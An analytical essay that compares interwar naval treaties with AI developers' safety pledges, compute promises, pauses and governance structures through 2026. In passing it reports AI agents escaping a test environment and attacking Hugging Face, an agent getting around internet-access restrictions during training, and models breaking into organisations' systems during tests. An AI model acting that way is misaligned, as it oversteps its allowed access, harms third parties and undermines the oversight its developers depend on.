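Navies could build as many smaller warships as they liked, provided each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. The leading navies soon began building cruisers up to both limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for total tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan, because France and Italy would not accept them.

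The London treaty also loosened the ratio for Japan, which got about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. By then the cruisers of the 1920s were in service or on order, so the negotiators had to set limits that accommodated them.

The London treaty was more lenient than the Washington treaty about some surplus battleships. It let Japan keep the battleship *Hiei* as a training ship after removing guns and armour. When the limits ended, Japan rebuilt *Hiei* as a battleship, which it could not have done if the ship had been scrapped. If an agreement only requires chips to be switched off, their owner could likewise return them to use, and much faster than Japan rebuilt *Hiei*.

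### Why did Japan leave?

The Washington treaty was to run until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It asked for naval equality with the United States and Britain, failed to get it, and left the next conference in January 1936. The following year it began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited the size of individual ships but not the total tonnage of each fleet.

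Money already spent on ships explains much of the 1922 bargain but little of why the treaty ended. It helps explain the retention of *Mutsu*, the four battleships that followed from it and the converted carriers. By 1934, however, Japan had no half-built battleships that the treaty kept it from finishing. Most of its capital ships were nearly 20 years old, so the argument was about the next generation, on which Japan had spent almost nothing. The United States, which had given up the most unfinished ships, wanted the limits to continue.

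Japan's changing politics explain more. In 1921 Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, saw that a limit on Japan would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japanese moderates also feared the cost of an arms race. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League of Nations, and officers who resented the naval ratios had gained control of naval policy. Japan's aims had changed, and the agreement set a first exit date at which it could lawfully leave.

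Technology played a smaller part. Aircraft and submarines made battleship tonnage a poorer measure of naval strength, and the treaty had allowed for such changes by scheduling a conference on technical developments. But a better measure would not have satisfied a government that wanted equality.

### How far do these records apply to AI?

The buildings and power connections of a data centre last for decades, as ships, roads and water pipes do. A limit on AI computing power would also involve few parties, because a handful of companies in two countries own much of the world's supply. The naval limits depended mainly on three powers.

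Substitution is the closest parallel between these earlier limits and a limit on AI computing power. A cap on computing power for training would probably shift spending to uses the cap didn't cover, such as running finished models, just as the limit on battleships shifted spending to cruisers. Three of the five naval powers took eight years to agree to limit cruisers too, and the other two never agreed.

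Chips age much faster than battleships. A navy could stop building battleships for ten years and still have a usable fleet, while a developer that bought no chips for ten years would have almost nothing worth running. The short life of chips could also help a limit on chips, because rivals with unequal stocks could reach an agreed ratio within about six years, instead of 20 for battleships.

A battleship under construction was also easier to observe than what a data centre's chips are computing, though the data centre itself is about as visible as a shipyard. Battleships took years to build, and the signatories promised to tell each other when they laid a keel and how large the ship would be. Even so, Japan and Italy built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and their rivals couldn't prove it.

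Ownership may be the largest difference from the naval case. Governments owned the battleships, which earned nothing and were expensive to finish and run, so cancelling them saved public money. Private companies own most AI data centres and expect to profit from them, so a government that agreed to a tight cap would impose losses on shareholders and lenders, who might sue or demand compensation.

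In that respect a data centre is more like a concession. But the governments that awarded concessions wanted more pipes and roads, so a company's refusal to build threatened them more than it would threaten a government that wants less computing power. The Latin American rates are also a poor guide to what would happen in richer countries. Guasch and colleagues regard frequent renegotiation as a feature of developing countries, where courts and regulators are often too weak to hold either side to a contract.

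## What became of AI companies' voluntary safety pledges as investment grew?

Most AI safety pledges are made by a developer alone, unlike a concession or a naval treaty, where each party can ask for something in return for a change. The developer can rewrite its pledge whenever it likes, so the old terms don't survive as a default from which others could bargain. Amodei argued in a June 2025 newspaper article that companies might have less incentive to disclose their safety practices as their models grew more powerful, and that a law might have to make them do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

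### A fifth of an old stock

Early in 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was becoming more cautious about creating and deploying models. That July it set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Press reports put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion by then, and OpenAI rented most of its computing power from Microsoft.

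The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later published the company's total capacity for each year, and her figures show how quickly the promised amount shrank relative to the total.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity, in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
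| The same amount as a share of the total | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Anyone who took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have expected more than nine times as much by 2025 as the wording required. This calculation is rough, partly because OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received as "secured", which would make the promise larger. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a team left with 2023 chips would have had less than 2.1% of OpenAI's actual computing power in 2025.

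The wording also left the schedule open. In May 2024, Fortune reported that people involved were unsure whether the team should get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it in the last year. At 5% a year, the share in 2025 would have been about 0.5%.

The promise failed before OpenAI's growth had much time to dilute it. Fortune's unnamed sources said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

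That August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts company-wide. This version no longer mentions the computing resources OpenAI had in 2023, so it could amount to more. But "safety efforts" may include testing and filtering that OpenAI would need to sell its products anyway. OpenAI has published no accounts that would let an outsider check either version.

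The researchers who had not received their promised chips were best placed to object. But until May 2024, staff who left OpenAI and criticised it risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the exit agreements that allowed this after the press reported them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models by how dangerous they could be and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Six days later Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company.

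Even this promise had an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. The October 2024 version added an exception that was much more likely to apply. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

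In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change, narrowing the security standard for its next level of models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it announced that it was applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, drew attention to the timing, which left outsiders almost no chance to object before Anthropic relied on the weaker standard.

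Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic said it would delay development if it was clearly ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also promised regular risk reports, a published plan for safety work and safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. By then it had announced at least $80 billion of computing deals. That month it also raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The company updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

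Anthropic gave several reasons for the February change. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become less willing to regulate. Some safeguards planned for the most capable models, such as protection against theft by a determined state, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

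The last argument depends on how much other developers learn from the careful one. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe and three rivals add 2 points each, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses and its rivals then neglect safety enough that each adds 2.5 points, the total rises to 7.5. If each rival adds 2.2 points instead, the total falls to 6.6 and the pause helps. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that it is large.

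The new promise is more credible in theory, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm in the lead may slow down on its own when the danger is great enough. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has said, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader may seldom apply. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time magazine that the change suggested methods of assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's staff had reason to object too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei has written that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Those recruits had given up other jobs partly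 because of such practices.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical risk. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they brought the risk down to high or lower. In April 2025 the company replaced these rules with requirements for particular safeguards. It also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

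Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by the time of the first version. By the second, OpenAI had also announced a $40 billion funding round and, with partners in January 2025, Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. By November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Under the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Loosening safeguards in secret would therefore be a breach, as it would have been under the old framework, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met the first and third conditions.

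Several developers with such a clause could loosen their safeguards in turn. Suppose three of them each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a severe accident, and one relaxes its safeguards until its chance is 4%. If the other two then each move to 2%, both remain more protective than the first, and each can say it added only one percentage point to a combined risk that was already about 6%. The combined risk would have risen from about 3% to about 8%, with the last two points coming from companies that followed their own frameworks.

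The clause may also work as a threat, since a rival gains less from dropping its safeguards if it expects others to follow. The threat would deter a rival only if losing its head start mattered more to it than the gain from being first. Carrying out the threat would also put the public at risk, though the public has no say in OpenAI's decision.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would treat risks as intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $230 billion on capital projects in 2024, about a third of what they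 planned for 2026.

The companies did better at publishing safety frameworks than at writing strong ones. METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, though some came late. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had a draft ready for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version. A study led by Lily Stelling gave the 12 frameworks scores of 8% to 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Companies had not committed to meeting these criteria, so a low score does not mean a company broke its pledge.

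In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its voluntary safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments, and no organisation was responsible for deciding who was right.

The promise not to develop a model at all would be the most expensive to keep. It is also the hardest to break, because each company sets its own thresholds and could revise one instead of stopping when a model came close to it. Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the spirit of this promise, since the company might now continue without safeguards it once considered necessary. Whether the revision conflicts with the promise's wording depends on which risks Anthropic now defines as intolerable.

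### OpenAI stops some of its training

Until the summer of 2026, companies had loosened the terms of their pledges as investment grew. That summer, OpenAI began to restrain itself in ways that took time and computing power, even though it had far more at stake than in 2023.

In July, OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for hacking, as defined in the company's own framework. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The largest such training run it had planned was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

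| | Stopped or delayed | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
| Research use of models | Work that could run code or reach the internet, until OpenAI had reviewed it | Work that OpenAI had cleared |
| Astra | Many jobs, until their systems met new security standards | Jobs that already met them, with safety work first in line to move |

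New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. These measures took real resources, but part of the pause was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after officially rating it critical for hacking. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

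In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman presented the pause as keeping an old promise. He said OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities outstripped safety, and that it "will act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry worked on shared standards. The claim has some basis. OpenAI had treated critical models as a special case since 2023, and that category now triggered a delay when the company had much more to lose from one. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed such dangers. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that several research leaders now shared the work under its head of safety.

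A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and much of the tool use of its most capable models. In the last week of the month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits testers gave it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes the decision to poor safety evaluations. OpenAI gave up any revenue the new model would have earned from October onwards, but continued to sell GPT-6 Astra.

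Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that the company made such decisions without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. The statement does not include the length of the pause or a figure for the cost.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei has said that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Selected companies were already using the model by April. Richard Whaling, an outside researcher, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic might have had motives besides safety. Still, the company began withholding its best model the same month it dropped its general promise to pause.

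On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human intentions. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

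Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) report that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trained its most sensitive models on closely guarded clusters of chips. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Smaller research projects continued, and safety and security research was exempt from the wait.

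Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are closely matched and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

The financial cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks of those payments come to about $4.3 billion, but Anthropic owes them whether or not pretraining starts. The money would be wasted only if the chips sat idle, and Anthropic can use them to serve customers or do other research. The main cost is therefore that the next model, and the revenue from it, will probably arrive later.

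*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the safety work is finished. It kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in early November. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

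That disclosure places the decision before Anthropic's sale of $81 billion of shares to the public, although the announcement came 11 days after the sale. The company therefore had not waited to receive investors' money before deciding. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so there was no sign that investors wanted to punish it. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and some funds had to buy it.

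A broader pledge has fared less well. In September Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomes the access evaluators have been given but finds that it falls short of what was promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

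### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

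The companies made this commitment after most of the spending described so far, so it shows what they were willing to promise once the capital was there, but not whether an earlier promise would survive that spending. An auditor and a board committee cost very little next to a data centre, and the accord limits neither computing power nor releases. It may last because it requires little of its signatories, like the treaties in Barrett's model that can keep many members. A company that disliked an auditor's findings would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but other signatories could do little except complain.

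### Do the dates fit the explanations?

| When | Change | Direction | Money at stake by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes the team it had promised a fifth of its 2023 compute | Looser | About $13 billion from Microsoft |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | Looser | A $40 billion funding round and the $500 billion Stargate plan |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Looser | A $30 billion funding round and at least $80 billion of computing deals |
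| August–September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | Tighter | Plans for about $1.4 trillion, announced in 2025 |
| October–November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Tighter | Roughly $800 billion of computing commitments |

The last column mixes investments, plans and contracts, so it shows only that the sums grew. Even a single company's total is uncertain. The $800 billion figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but a month earlier, reports on a draft of the same prospectus gave $518 billion.

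The last two rows show that sunk capital doesn't simply make promises looser. The data-centre example suggested, more narrowly, that pressure to loosen comes from idle chips and from debts that a company can't repay while keeping to the limit. OpenAI's chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and the safety team lost out because product and research teams wanted them too. The teams would have competed for such valuable equipment even if OpenAI could have returned every chip for a full refund.

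Debt could matter more in future. Anthropic's customers pay mostly for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and in default on its loans, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before it sold its shares, enough to afford a six-week delay. Investment may have affected how both companies restrained themselves, since they chose measures that kept their products on sale, but a cautious company with no debts might have done the same.

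Anthropic and OpenAI both gave competition as a reason for loosening their pledges, Anthropic in its argument of February 2026 and OpenAI in the wording of its clause. Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that competitive pressure pushes it to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*. In June, as Stan noted, both companies warned about the speed of AI development and released their most powerful models so far within the same two weeks.

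Yet rivalry had not eased when the companies changed direction. OpenAI first paused in August, before its rivals endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, so the endorsements can't explain that pause. Anthropic delayed after a quarter in which Mowshowitz thought it had lost ground to OpenAI. It disclosed the delay in a prospectus in which, on his reading, it ruled out slowing the frontier alone. The endorsements may have made Anthropic's delay easier, since a pledge can change what each firm expects of the other in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

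New information fits OpenAI's behaviour best. The company paused in August after an attack by its own agents and a warning about Astra, and again in September within days of another escape. Anthropic's case is less clear. In July it revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. From August to October, METR worked inside the company to study how fast its models were improving, and in early November it estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic may have known some of this when it decided on the delay, but Amodei attributes the decision to a higher standard and not to any event.

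The same explanation fits the earlier loosening poorly. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic did learn that danger was harder to measure and safeguards harder to build than it had hoped. This made the promise harder to keep, but it did not mean that the risk was lower.

Politics also helps explain the timing of some changes. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Four months later the company cited the political climate when it weakened its safety policy. But in the same week it refused the Defense Department's demand to drop two restrictions on military use, so it was not simply giving way to the government. By September 2026 the political pressure had reversed. Berkowitz reports that, with an election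 51 days away, legislators thought restraining AI would win votes, and that Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law.

More than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. But the companies' pledges unsettled some startups that buy their models, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Politics may have influenced the announcements more than the decisions. In October, Anthropic mentioned its delay as a risk to investors, and in November it included the delay in an essay asking Congress for legislation.

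These cases can't separate the four causes, because they come mostly from two companies, and investment, rivalry, the models' abilities and political attention all grew over the same three years. A proper comparison would need a frontier developer that faced the same news and rivals but had committed little capital, and none existed. The record also leaves out any promise that a company was tempted to break but quietly kept.

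The loosening and the tightening also aren't quite comparable, because the loosening changed written rules, which apply until someone rewrites them, while most of the tightening consisted of decisions that companies can reverse at any time. Apart from OpenAI's special treatment of critical models, the pauses of 2026 are therefore evidence that a heavily invested company will sometimes restrain itself, but much weaker evidence that it will keep a promise it made when it was small. Anthropic's decision in January 2027 would be a better test if the company had published beforehand what its security and alignment work must achieve before pretraining can begin.

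## Have legally binding limits on AI companies held better?

A developer can change a voluntary pledge on its own, but changing a legally binding limit requires the consent of another party, such as an investor, customer, regulator or legislature, which can refuse or ask for something in return. Binding limits on AI companies have also changed often, but several of the changes required concessions from the developer.

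### OpenAI's profit cap and its nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money, subject to two limits. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also controlled the business. Press reports later said OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

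OpenAI's board used its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust instead.

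Nobody breached the charter in this episode. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but if the staff had left, it would have controlled a company with very few employees. The staff also had money at stake, as they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The board was in much the same position as a government that can legally close a data centre but can't accept the disruption.

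In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control in return for shares. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and the $40 billion funding round of March 2025 would shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The investors' leverage therefore came more from money they could still withhold than from money OpenAI had already spent.

The nonprofit had the stronger position, since the profit cap and the board's control would both stay in place without a deal. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could also act on the public's behalf to challenge any misuse of a charity's assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October.

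OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether that was a fair exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' capped claims added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI ended up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the cap would have paid nothing, while its 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. At $5 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit $4 trillion and the new ones $1.3 trillion, before counting the extra shares. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI were worth about $1.35 trillion.

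OpenAI had justified the cap by saying that profits might be enormous, but if they are, the nonprofit will now receive less than it would have under the cap. The cap held as a default, since the nonprofit was paid to give it up, but most of its purpose was lost.

Control by the nonprofit held up better. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware also required the directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

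These rights are specific, and some are clearer than what the nonprofit had before. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that such directors will be dazzled by the potential profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

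Altman, or someone he designates, still makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee would have to overrule him, and it would face the same staff and investors as the board did in 2023, with far more money at stake. The purpose of nonprofit control has formally survived, but nobody can be sure it will hold in practice until the committee tries to stop a release that management wants.

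### Microsoft and the clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. In return it got a licence to use OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI.

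The board could therefore cut Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, off from the most valuable models by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. The clause was meant to keep such models under the nonprofit's control, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare early. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at a fifth. At that rate, if OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, ending the payments would save it $6 billion a year. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and a court settling a dispute would have had to decide what counts as "most economically valuable work". In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, tied to about $100 billion of profit for the earliest investors.

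Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and depended on it for much of its computing power. Each company could impose large losses on the other, and in October 2025 they traded concessions.

| Subject | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel of experts must verify it |
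| Microsoft's rights to later models | None once the board declares AGI | Continue until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Restricted | Allowed |
| OpenAI's purchases of computing power | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | OpenAI may buy elsewhere, and commits to $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |

Microsoft also came out of the restructuring with about 27% of OpenAI. The clause had remained the default until then, since Microsoft had to give something up to escape it. But Microsoft now keeps access to the models the clause was meant to withhold, which defeats its original purpose.

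Payments still depended on AGI, since they were to continue until the expert panel verified it. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again and removed this link too. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far its technology has advanced. A fixed date is easier to trust than an expert panel, which is easier to trust than a board with billions of dollars at stake.

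The same contract contained a sort of compute cap. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that the earlier terms limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. The October 2025 agreement kept a computing threshold only for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology before AGI, and set it far above the largest training runs of the time. The two companies had agreed on the original cap to protect OpenAI from competition, and they loosened it when OpenAI wanted something else more, with no public involvement in either decision.

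### The Pentagon's demand for broader use

The American Defense Department accepted Anthropic's usage rules when it signed up, then asked for different ones after it had started using the product. It had access to Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir, a defence contractor, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

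In January 2026 the department decided that its AI contracts should permit any lawful use. It gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the two restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use a law on wartime production to force the company to comply, or to designate it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to switch, and the department made the designation.

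The department depended on Claude more than Anthropic depended on the contract. Claude had been the first frontier model on the department's classified networks, and replacing it would take months. The contract's maximum value was about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, then $14 billion. If the bargaining had involved only the contract, Anthropic could have walked away with little financial loss.

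The designation let the government threaten business many times larger than its own purchases from Anthropic. Many large companies supply the military, and they had reason to fear that using Claude would endanger their own contracts. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures and called them unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different statute, while it considered that case. AllMind lists a final judgment of 27 August in which the San Francisco court held that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

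A ruling like this limits how the government may punish a supplier but does not require it to buy from one, and agencies can normally end a contract they no longer want. Anthropic's restrictions survived in the literal sense that it never agreed to change them, but the customer they were written for stopped accepting them.

Their purpose depended on what the department could get elsewhere. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes as the general standard but said the contract still reflected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics thought the wording was too weak, and within days OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This is a rare case of both parties agreeing to tighten the terms. They did so before the department had built much on OpenAI's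 models, and while OpenAI was losing goodwill among its users and staff.

### Who can dissolve Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a special class of shares, called Class T, for the trust at the close of a funding round in 2023. That round raised $450 million. The company sold $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, so the commitment predates nearly all of the company's capital.

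A large enough majority of stockholders could change Anthropic's trust arrangement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says the required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. This is an unusual attempt to make a commitment harder to change as more money comes to depend on it. Outsiders could not easily learn how large the majority had to be. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the company's charter had no clause letting other shareholders override the trust, so that power must have been in the trust agreement, which was not public.

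The flotation changed who holds power at Anthropic. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the company's prospectus. The first had no special share for the founders, but a later one added a single Class F share, owned by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that share 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. The share has no expiry date, and selling more ordinary shares does not dilute it.

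| Question | Before the flotation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the seven directors? | The trust four, common shareholders two, preferred investors one | The trust three, ordinary shareholders three (with the founders holding a majority), and one whom the trust nominates with a board committee's consent |
| Who could end the trust's power? | A large majority of stockholders, growing over time | All seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders |

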